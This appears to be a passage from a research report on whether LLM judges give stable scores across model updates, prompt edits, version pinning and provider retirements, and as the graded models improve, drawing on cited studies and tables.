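The old-against-new figures are the reported excess plus the average of the two repeat rates. They differ from the 37%, 39% and 59% above because those were calculated differently. Mistral's figure is 34% here instead of 59%, probably because the new version's scores contain so many ties that the shortlist depends on how the analysis breaks them.

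For Qwen, most of the turnover would have happened without an update, because rerunning the judge replaces about a quarter of the list. Gemma's update had a much larger effect than noise. Mistral's excess of 14 points means little, because it averages two very different repeat rates. A second run of Mistral's old version replaced 38% of the list, more than the update did in this calculation. A second run of the new version replaced only 3%, but that is because a fixed rule broke ties the same way each time.

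Comparing the whole ranking gives steadier results than comparing the shortlist. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when agreements and disagreements are equally common. For Qwen, it was 0.61 between versions and at least 0.68 between runs of the same version. The corresponding figures were 0.51 and 0.70 for Gemma, and 0.19 and 0.34 for Mistral. All three updates changed the ranking more than rerunning the same version did, though only slightly for Qwen.

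A team can't use one judge's noise figure for another. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on Arena-Hard at a temperature of 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

Switching to a judge from another model family usually changes the ranking more than updating the same judge. When Zhang and Yang compared judges across families on the same pool, 40% to 77% of the shortlist changed. The ranking of whole systems can change too. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three providers compare nine chatbots on 4,000 pairs of answers that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

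### Does the newer version simply know more?

A newer judge may mark a proposal differently because it has information that the older one lacks, such as the finished paper or the fact that a dataset has errors. In that case, the update has changed the judge's evidence but not necessarily its standards, and giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together.

Zhang and Yang tested this by attaching extra material to the proposals. In one condition, both versions of Qwen and Gemma received a packet of plain facts that another model, phi-4, had extracted from the proposal. For example, the packet for a proposal that applied reinforcement learning to a decision problem listed the algorithm and the four planned datasets. In a placebo condition, the packet instead contained facts of similar form that didn't help in judging the proposal, such as a definition of reinforcement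 learning. The comparison covered 128 proposals, 80 for Qwen and 48 for Gemma.

| What both versions received | Qwen: new version more lenient by | Gemma: new version stricter by |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Rubric and facts from the proposal | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Rubric and placebo facts | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

The real facts narrowed the gap by an average of 0.06 SD, with an interval that includes zero. This result alone rules out only effects of 0.143 SD or more, so the facts could still explain a fair part of the gap, which is about 0.3 SD. The placebo provides much stronger evidence against this, because irrelevant facts narrowed the gap more than real ones did, and the interval for the difference rules out an advantage of more than 0.01 SD for the real facts. Any effect of the packets probably came from adding a block of text to the prompt, though this is uncertain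 because the placebo's own effect was statistically significant for Qwen but not for Gemma.

But these facts were deliberately bland and covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had identified, so we cannot tell from this result whether more relevant information would help.

In a further condition, the researchers therefore gave the judges a "defect certificate", a short list of a proposal's weaknesses drawn from its reviews, with words about their severity removed. The certificate for the reinforcement-learning proposal listed the risk that the modified algorithm might lose its theoretical guarantees. The placebo was a certificate from a different proposal, similar in length, style and how authoritative it sounded.

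The results were mixed. Certificates narrowed the gap on flawed proposals by 0.18 SD more than plain facts did, but the interval just includes zero. An unplanned comparison with the placebo certificates showed a significant effect of 0.21 SD. The researchers then preregistered a repeat on Mistral and found no effect, but they used only 33 proposals. The interval runs from −0.49 to +0.33 SD, so the repeat could easily have missed an effect of 0.21. The certificates also covered only 29% of the reviewers' concerns. A complete, expert-written list of flaws might still bring two versions closer together.

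When the researchers attached a placebo certificate to a clean proposal, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new Qwen by 0.30. The update made the judge less swayed by criticism that did not apply.

Familiarity with the published papers might explain a small part of Qwen's shift. The new version could identify 29% of the proposals and the old one 12%, and the shift was 0.16 SD larger on the proposals the new version recognised. But those proposals also came from older and better papers, so recognition may not be the cause. The new version was still 0.29 SD more lenient on papers from 2026, which memory can't explain because they postdate the models' training data.

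The two versions seem to assess some proposals differently. In an unplanned analysis, a DeepSeek model compared the old and new rationales for proposals whose score had moved by at least one point. It classed the rationales as the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the judge cited different defects. Nobody checked the DeepSeek model's comparisons against human ones, so the exact shares are uncertain. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that both versions assess the criteria identically and differ only in how they combine and report them.

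### Why one correction does not fit every output

Suppose an update raises one proposal's score by two points and lowers another's by one, so the average rises by half a point. Subtracting half a point from both new scores restores the old average, but the first score is still 1.5 points too high and the second 1.5 points too low, and the gap between them is the same as before the subtraction.

Zhang and Yang tried a correction that could also stretch or squeeze the scale:

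new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

They fitted the two numbers, γ and δ, on 24 anchors. They decided before the test that, to pass, the correction had to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on the other proposals. The correction failed for Qwen and Gemma, and for Mistral there was hardly any variation left to predict.

For Qwen, the correction overshot, leaving a gap slightly larger than the original in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it made the gap more than thirteen times as large. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range for fitting a line. The fitted γ was 2.5 and δ was −11.67, so an old score of 4 became −1.67.

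Bad anchors were only part of the problem. The researchers refitted the line on random samples from the pool, which represent ordinary proposals better than the anchors do. With samples of 80 proposals, the typical correction removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's, and for Gemma it met the two-thirds target in 23% of the samples.

Even where the average improved, individual scores barely improved. A line fitted on the whole pool reduced the SD of the proposal-level differences from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen (7%) and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma (3%). Zhang and Yang report these reductions as under 8%. More flexible conversions did no better. The best of five reduced the average error in predicting Qwen's new scores from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, all five predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did.

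These results mean different things for the two judges. To see how stable the differences between proposals were, the researchers calculated them separately from two sets of runs and correlated the results. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the differences were noise that no conversion could have predicted. The conversion's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen's criteria changed. Averaging several runs per proposal would probably help more than a better conversion formula.

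The correlation for Gemma was 0.81, so the differences were real and repeatable. Features such as a proposal's length and the reviewers' scores explained 46% of their variance, and the new version scored longer proposals relatively higher. Length does not seem to be the cause, because shortening 24 proposals by about a third left the gap almost unchanged. Together with the change in ranking, this is good evidence that the new Gemma weighs criteria differently, though the study can't identify which criteria gained or lost weight.

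Educational testing has a similar rule for converting scores between two exams. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) explains that the scores must measure the same thing, even if it is a complex mixture of skills. If they don't, the right conversion can differ between groups of examinees, as *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) points out. The right conversion between the two Gemma versions also differs by group, since a correction would have to raise the new scores if it were based on weak proposals and lower them if it were based on strong ones.

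A single correction can also fail when a judge is compared with human markers instead of an older judge. Sunkavalli found that a judge's severity varied with essay quality on three of the four sets of English essays, and that the pattern was reversed on one of those three.

### The same updates on computer code

Three updates are too few to estimate how often each kind of change occurs. Gemma also grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters, so its result is not purely the effect of a new version. Almost all the evidence comes from one rubric applied to machine-learning proposals. The proposals' quality labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read the full papers, including results that the judges never saw.

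To test whether the changes carried over to other work, Zhang and Yang had the same six judges review 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a known bug. Mistral-Small 3.2 did not collapse on this task, where its most common score made up 31% of its scores, and it separated good code from bad about as well as its predecessor (1.50 against 1.66). But it was 0.79 SD more lenient, with an average score of 6.83 instead of 5.04. Qwen, which had shifted clearly on the proposals, barely moved on the code. Gemma's average again showed no clear shift, and its new version was again much better at separating good from bad.

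A team that checked the Mistral update only on code would have found the judge lenient but usable, and might have thought it reasonable to subtract a constant from its scores. With a similar rubric, the same judge was nearly useless for ranking research proposals. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend testing a new judge on labelled examples of the work it will grade. Even these anchors may not measure the size of the shift accurately. They overstated Gemma's shift on the proposals and, in a later comparison, understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to the stricter GPT-5.5.

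## Can pinning the judge's version keep the measurement fixed?

A team can avoid the shifts described so far for a while by not updating its judge. API providers usually serve the same weights under a fixed model name for one to two years, though Google replaced one such model after eight weeks. Downloaded weights remain usable as long as the team keeps the files and can run them. But neither kind of pinning prevents changes to the prompt, the rubric or the code that reads the score, and those changes can move scores as much as changing the model.

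### Four levels of pinning

| What the team pins | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A "latest" alias | Only the product line | Everything, including the weights |
| A fixed API version | The weights, until the provider retires them | Serving software, safety filters, the team's own prompt and code |
| Downloaded weights, checked by hash | The weights, permanently | Serving software, numerical precision, prompt and code |
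| A full record | Weights, prompt, rubric, decoding settings, score-reading code and serving software | Hardware, and noise between runs |

A "latest" alias is a name that the provider moves to a new model from time to time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the model behind `chat-latest` on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a team that used this alias for its judge had its judge change four times in five months. OpenAI recommends its other models for production. Google moved `gemini-flash-latest` to new models in January and May 2026. Google says it emails customers two weeks before such a switch, which may be enough time to compare the old and new judges.

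A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. On Anthropic's own API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that undated names like the second are aliases, and explains that the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI tells developers to use snapshots to keep a model's behaviour steady, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one name for that model, the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

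Pinning an API version fixes the model's weights, but the provider can still change the software around them. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model name, but it does update the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the output. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made such a change on September 25, 2026, when it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after releasing them. It kept the model names and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A judge built on either model could have changed that day if it grades charts or screenshots, but probably did not if it grades only text.

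Safety filters can also affect which outputs get a score. When Li rescored 1,498 answers with the same model and a stricter prompt, a content filter blocked three of them, so Li used their earlier scores. Three missing scores hardly affect an average over 1,498. Missing scores would matter more for a judge that grades replies to dangerous requests, because a filter is likely to block more of them.

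A team that runs the judge from downloaded weights, as Zhang and Yang did, controls the serving software. Sunkavalli notes that even then, a change in numerical precision or in how the server groups requests could shift how severely the judge grades.

A full record also covers the small rules in the scoring code. Sunkavalli's essay rubric allows only multiples of 40 on each criterion, but a judge might return 100, which is halfway between 80 and 120. The code always rounded halfway marks down, so 100 became 80. If an engineer rewrote it to round up, the same reply would produce a mark 40 points higher. Li's code guards against a similar accident with prompts by stopping with an error if someone requests a version that isn't on file.

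This record is safer in the team's own files than on a provider's platform. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts and run graders on its site, but scheduled both features for shutdown on November 30, 2026.

Decoding settings are becoming harder to pin on commercial APIs. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return the probabilities of its words. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the API version of October 21 returns an error if a request includes these settings. A team that runs its judge at temperature 0, or computes scores by averaging over the judge's probabilities, may therefore have to change its method when it moves to a newer model.

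### How long does an API version last?

| Provider | Minimum notice it states | A recent case | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 30 to November 30, 2026 | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: November 2 to December 1, 2026 | Fail, or go to a newer model |

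OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Anthropic has recently kept model versions available for a little over a year. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly twelve months after the date in its name, Sonnet 4 for thirteen and Sonnet 4.5 for fourteen. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and expects to keep it available until at least November 2027. So a team that uses an Anthropic judge to track its product for two years will probably have to replace the judge at least once.

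Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models cuts researchers off from ones they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but has set no date. Until that happens, nobody outside the company can use a retired judge to score a new target, so that cell in the earlier table of judges and targets stays empty.

These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock, where Sunkavalli ran the essay audit, sets its own dates. Google's *model versions* describes another schedule for Google's cloud platform, which blocks new users from a model a month before it retires and typically returns an error once the model has retired.

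### When a pinned name leads to a different model

A team that gets an error knows its judge is gone. On the Gemini API, however, Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to its successor, so the judge keeps returning scores. On October 8, 2026, it began redirecting `gemini-3.7-flash` requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier entry about the switch in the changelog. Google had released the older model only eight weeks before.

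Yu and colleagues found in their relevance-grading study that this update spoiled some grades but barely changed accuracy. A team that had pinned its judge to Gemini 3.7 Flash would have received the update without editing any code.

A dated model name doesn't prevent this either. In June 2025, Google redirected two dated preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the final release. Requests can also move to a different product line. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that from December 1, 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Six weeks before announcing this change, Google had said that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice.

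Google publishes these changes, so a team that follows the release notes can prepare for most of them. If a team assumes that a fixed name means a fixed model, it could combine several weeks of scores from two different judges into one series of measurements.

### Canaries

A canary is a fixed item that a team scores at intervals to check whether the judge has changed. Because the item stays the same, a change in its score beyond the usual noise must come from the judge. Detecting this change doesn't require human labels.

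Sunkavalli used twelve essays from outside the main sample. Every judge was due to mark them at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end. If a judge's marks shifted, the plan was to stop and discard the affected data.

The canaries caught a problem, but any ordinary request would have revealed it too. Between the Portuguese and English marking, Bedrock reclassified Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and blocked accounts like Sunkavalli's from using it. All twelve canary requests failed. Sunkavalli kept the finished Portuguese marks and continued with eleven judges, so Sonnet 4 has no English results.

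The episode provides no evidence that twelve canaries can detect a silent change, in which the judge still answers but scores differently. Sonnet 4 completed only one round of canaries, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese mark. Without an earlier round for comparison, the canaries cannot show whether the judge changed during the marking.

A small set of canary essays can miss a silent change in the judge. With only twelve essays, the average change between two versions of Sunkavalli's judges would have a standard error of about 14 to 30 points. A drop of 133 points, like the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, would stand out, but the 19-point drop between the two versions of Opus could easily be mistaken for noise.

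Sunkavalli later tested this by repeatedly drawing small sets of essays from the existing data and applying a paired t-test, which compares the two versions' marks on the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five updates at least 86% of the time, but the Opus update needed about 100. Tracking agreement with human marks worked less well. With twenty essays, it detected even the 133-point drop only 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

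More canaries cost little. The whole audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. At the same average price, marking 100 canaries every week for a year would cost roughly $20. But Sunkavalli's test raised a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing had changed, so a weekly check would raise two or three a year.

Canaries will be noisier on models that don't allow a temperature of 0. For the mid-priced and expensive judges in the audit, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 44% to 61% of the variation between repeated marks. A team that can't set the temperature to 0 will need to run each canary several times or use more canaries.

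The canaries should also resemble the work the judge grades, since a judge can fail on one kind of work but not another, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did.

### Same weights, different prompt

A team can pin the weights and still change its judge by editing the prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper from a 2026 ICLR workshop, gives an extreme example. A ChatGPT judge scored eight stored Gemini outputs from 0 to 10, using three versions of its prompt. The average score was 0 with the original prompt, 8 with the first revision and 10 with the second.

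The prompts produced opposite verdicts on a simple requirement, that each output have three sections. The judge failed all eight outputs on structure with the original prompt and passed all eight with either revision. Zhu, who wrote the study, calls this "judge-version sensitivity", but "version" here means the judge's prompt, not its model.

Eight outputs from one model are far too few to estimate how much a typical edit matters, and we can't tell from the scores which prompt was right. A short program could have checked for the three sections and left the judge to grade the rest.

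In a larger set of 48 outputs from the same study, Zhu made the format requirements in the target models' prompts less explicit and kept the judge's prompt fixed. Structural failures rose from 8 to 34, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that this drop came from the targets and the jump from 0 to 10 came from the judge.

Sunkavalli's data provide firmer evidence that the rubric matters. Eleven judges marked 125 of the Portuguese essays with a holistic rubric, which asks for one overall mark instead of five separate ones. This changed the judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, making some harsher and others more lenient. For comparison, the largest model update in the audit moved the average by 0.74. But rewording the five-part rubric in Portuguese left the judges' order of severity almost unchanged, so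 some edits are fairly harmless, though it is hard to know in advance which ones.

Zhu recommends that teams treat an edit to the judge's prompt like a change of model, by testing the edit on canaries, deciding beforehand what result would make them go back to the old prompt, and never pooling scores from different judge prompts. This seems sensible even though the study's sample is small, because rescoring stored outputs with both prompts is quick and cheap.

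### What did public benchmarks do when they changed judges?

Public benchmarks have had the same problem for years. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions from 2023, used GPT-4 as its judge. Its original scripts requested the model by the alias `gpt-4`, which OpenAI switched to a new snapshot that June, within weeks of the benchmark's release. Anyone who ran the scripts before and after the switch may have used different judges under the same name.

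AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. For version 2.0, its maintainers switched both the judge and the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo and kept a separate leaderboard for the old version. This avoids mixing the two sets of scores, but because the baseline changed too, comparing a model's win rates on the two leaderboards can't isolate the effect of the new judge.

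Arena-Hard also introduced new prompts and changed judges at the same time. Version 2.0 replaced GPT-4 Turbo with two judges, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, and has a separate leaderboard for each. Google's API now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models, and GPT-4.1 shuts down in January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to use the standard APIs to add a new model to either leaderboard with its original judge.

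### Open-weight or proprietary?

A team that cared only about permanence would choose an open-weight judge, since no provider can withdraw files the team already has. The usual objection is that proprietary judges are more accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges in March and April 2026, and its results suggest that this depends on the task.

The table shows seven of these judges. MT-Bench contains human preferences between pairs of answers. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer. Position bias measures how much a judge's verdicts depend on which answer comes first. It is 0 for a judge that favors neither position overall and 0.5 for one that always picks the same position. Prices are in dollars per million input tokens (pieces of words).

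| Judge | Weights | Price | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 5.00 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 2.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Open | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
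| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |

The open judges did about as well as the proprietary ones at matching human preferences. The best proprietary judges were clearly better at judging correctness, but Kimi and gpt-oss beat GPT-5.4 there. Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench. Newer models have overtaken most of these judges, so the exact gaps are out of date.

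Cost is harder to compare. By list price, gpt-oss was about 33 times cheaper than Opus, but Norman and colleagues counted only input, on the grounds that verdicts are short. A judge that reasons at length before answering will cost more. The prices are also for hosted models. A team that uses a hosted open model again depends on someone else's serving software, and perhaps on an intermediary's choice of provider. To get the full benefit of pinning by hash, the team has to run the model on hardware it controls, which can cost more than an API if the team grades only occasionally.

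Seven of this study's 13 proprietary judges will have become unavailable within about nine months of the tests. Anthropic has retired one, Google's API now sends requests for two others to newer models, and OpenAI will shut down four in January. Teams that downloaded the open models can still run the same weights, although a frozen judge may become less accurate as the models it grades improve.

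## Does a frozen judge stay accurate as the models it grades improve?

A frozen judge may become less accurate as the models it grades improve, because their outputs change. It should still give an old output the same score, apart from noise. In one set of experiments on maths problems, small judges trained on weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on stronger models' answers. In another, a larger judge with no special training rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

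Canaries can't detect this problem, because they are old outputs and their scores don't move. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls it "transport failure". The prompts can stay exactly the same, but a new target writes in a different style or at a different length, and the relation between the judge's score and the true quality changes. To test for it, a team needs human scores for some of the new target's outputs. It then checks whether this average is zero:

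E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

The function f predicts the human score Y from the prompt X and the judge's score S, based on earlier outputs. If Y minus the prediction averages −4 for the new model, f overestimates that model's human scores by four points.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used weak models to represent older ones and strong models to represent newer ones. All nine models answered olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR collection. The four weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were right 17% to 26% of the time. The five strong models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time.

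Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Both answers came from the same generator, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets also used the same questions. A verdict counted as right only if the judge picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

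The judges' base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers trained each with three recipes, using sample judgments from GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate judgments that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favour a right judgment over a wrong one. The third recipe combines the two. For every base model and recipe, they trained one judge on weak generators' answers and another on strong generators' answers. The table shows the accuracy of the two Mistral judges trained with DPO on questions outside their training data.

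| | Accuracy on weak generators' answers | Accuracy on strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak generators (J_weak) | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Judge trained on strong generators (J_strong) | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two cells of such a table. In their notation, the top-right cell, 65.4%, is Acc_strong(J_weak).

| Measure | Formula | Mistral, DPO | Range, maths | Range, MMLU-Pro |
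|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | −3.2 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | +4.4 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | −2.3 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | −3.4 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

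FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on old models' answers grades new models' answers. For the Mistral judge, accuracy falls from 68.6% to 65.4%, a change of −3.2 points. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from training on the new models' answers instead. BackCompatibility measures how much accuracy that retraining loses on the old models' answers, and CompatibilityShift measures how much less accurate the retrained judge is on old answers than on new ones.

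FutureProof was negative for all nine maths judges and for all six judges trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. The drops for the MMLU-Pro judges were under two points. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so a drop of less than three points for a single judge could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain drops for all 15.

### Stale training or harder answers?

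A negative FutureProof doesn't show that a judge's training is out of date, since strong generators' answers are probably just harder to judge. The three base models, which had no judge training, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the strong generators' maths answers. Their average loss was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of staleness, because both judges grade the same answers and differ only in their training data. It was positive in every case. Retraining also helped more on new answers than on old ones for every trained judge, by 2.2 to 8.8 points in maths and 0.5 to 3.0 on MMLU-Pro. The retrained Mistral judge, for example, gained 4.4 points on new answers and lost 2.3 on old ones, a difference of 6.6 before rounding. Trained judges therefore specialise in the kind of answer they trained on. If strong generators' answers were simply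 better training material for any purpose, the retrained judges should have improved about as much on old answers.

Retraining with SFT alone raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, while the recipes with DPO raised it by 4.0 to 7.6 points in maths. The reported accuracies don't support Singh and colleagues' claim that larger judges gain more from retraining. With DPO, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral gained 4.4 points and Ministral 8B gained 4.3. With the combined recipe, the smaller model gained more (7.6 points against 5.9).

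These judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new models. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on fresh answers to training questions with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. The maths judges lost about five percentage points on average, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. A fine-tuned judge will probably get worse when users start asking about different things, even if the model it grades stays the same.

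### Does topping up the training help?

A team could train the old judge further on new answers instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with the three DPO judges in maths. After the original three passes through the weak generators' answers, they added one pass through the strong generators' answers.

| Accuracy on strong generators' answers | Old judge | Old judge with extra training | New judge |
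|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The extra training gained 3.3 points for Llama and almost nothing for Ministral and Mistral. Singh and colleagues report that FutureProof improved for all three judges, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mainly because they got worse on the weak generators' answers, which narrowed the gap. By the paper's own formula, a new judge was still 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead of the topped-up one, although Singh and colleagues say the benefit of training from scratch largely disappeared for these two models. The near-zero benefit they describe seems to be the topped-up judge's gain over the old judge. More passes might have helped, since the new judges trained on the strong answers for about three times as long.

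*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the judge's scores also train the target. The judge has two parts. One model reads several of the target's answers to a prompt and writes a list of weighted yes/no criteria that should tell them apart. A frozen model checks each answer against the list, and the score is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

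The researchers trained the criteria-writer on the original target's answers and used it to improve the target. Further training on the improved target's answers made the criteria-writer a better judge, while further training on the original target's answers "can degrade" it. The researchers also continued training the improved target, once with the updated criteria-writer and once with the earlier one. The updated version produced larger gains on all four writing and chat benchmarks.

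A likely reason is that criteria stop distinguishing between answers once every answer meets them. In the paper's example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane. The criteria from an untrained criteria-writer covered only whether each answer showed its steps and used the right formula. Both did, so both scored 15, although one relied on an absurdly high rotation speed. After training, the criteria covered how each answer estimated its quantities, and the scores were 53 and 24.

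This is limited evidence about freezing, because the judge that degraded was not frozen. It kept training on old data, and overfitting may explain its decline. The earlier criteria-writer was frozen and still helped the target, though less. The experiment also covers only one further round with 8-billion-parameter models.

### What about judges that nobody fine-tuned?

Most teams prompt a general-purpose model instead of training their own judge. A prompted judge hasn't been trained to grade a particular set of older answers, so it may lose accuracy more slowly. But it can still have trouble grading a stronger model.

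In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both judge and generator. The judge had to say whether a single solution was correct without seeing the reference answer. The problems covered maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and all had known answers.

Most judges recognised correct solutions well. When the generator was stronger, they did so slightly better but were much worse at catching wrong solutions. In maths, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. A bias towards models from the same family might explain part of this drop, since the judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

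Stronger models seem to make errors that are harder for a frozen judge to detect. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, so its solution looks much like a correct one.

This can make a target appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose half of a target's answers are correct both before and after an update, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones each time. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers before the update, the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 61%. If the wrong answers are more plausible after the update and the judge rejects only 17% of them, the pass rate rises to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 87%.

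Singh and colleagues' untrained judges lost only a few points by comparison, probably in part because they had to choose between two answers. A judge that has come to accept too many answers can still choose the better of two. Qwen3 32B is also stronger than most of their generators.

### When the target overtakes the judge

A frozen judge can also underrate a target that has surpassed it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for an extreme case in which each question has two possible answers, the judge uses its own answers as the key, and every target is right wherever the judge is right. The judge then ranks the targets in the reverse of their true order.

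Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions. A target that is right on 90% disagrees with the judge on 10% and scores 90%. If the target improves to 95%, it disagrees with the judge on 15% and scores only 85%. Real targets don't improve this neatly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank ten leading models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

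A team can correct a judge's average score with human labels, but the judge saves less human labeling as the target catches up with it. For pass/fail verdicts, let b be the share of the target's outputs that are good and a the share of verdicts that are right. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a is at least one half and no greater than b, the squared correlation ρ² between the verdicts and the truth is at most one half. The judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is then at most 2. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge would therefore still need at least 500, however many outputs the judge grades.

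If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the target, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that is wrong on 10% of outputs could in principle reduce the labels by a factor of eight for a target that fails 40% of the time, but by at most a factor of two once the target fails only 10% of the time. The actual reduction is usually smaller. In the main experiments, it stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

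The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. Checking whether a reply is in the customer's language should stay easy however good the target becomes. A reference answer should help too, because judges without one often work out their own. On Zhou and colleagues' harder problems, 39% of rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the judge's own answer.

Using a more capable judge is less certain to help. Zhou and colleagues found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better judges, but GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5 7B at filtering out strong generators' errors. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4o and may catch many of those errors, but the models they grade have also improved.

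These studies all use differences between models as a stand-in for time. The strong generators in Singh and colleagues' study are often larger as well as newer. None of the studies followed one leading model for a year or two and compared its grades with new human labels. Most of the tasks also have a known right answer, so it is unclear how quickly a judge of essays or customer service would lose accuracy.

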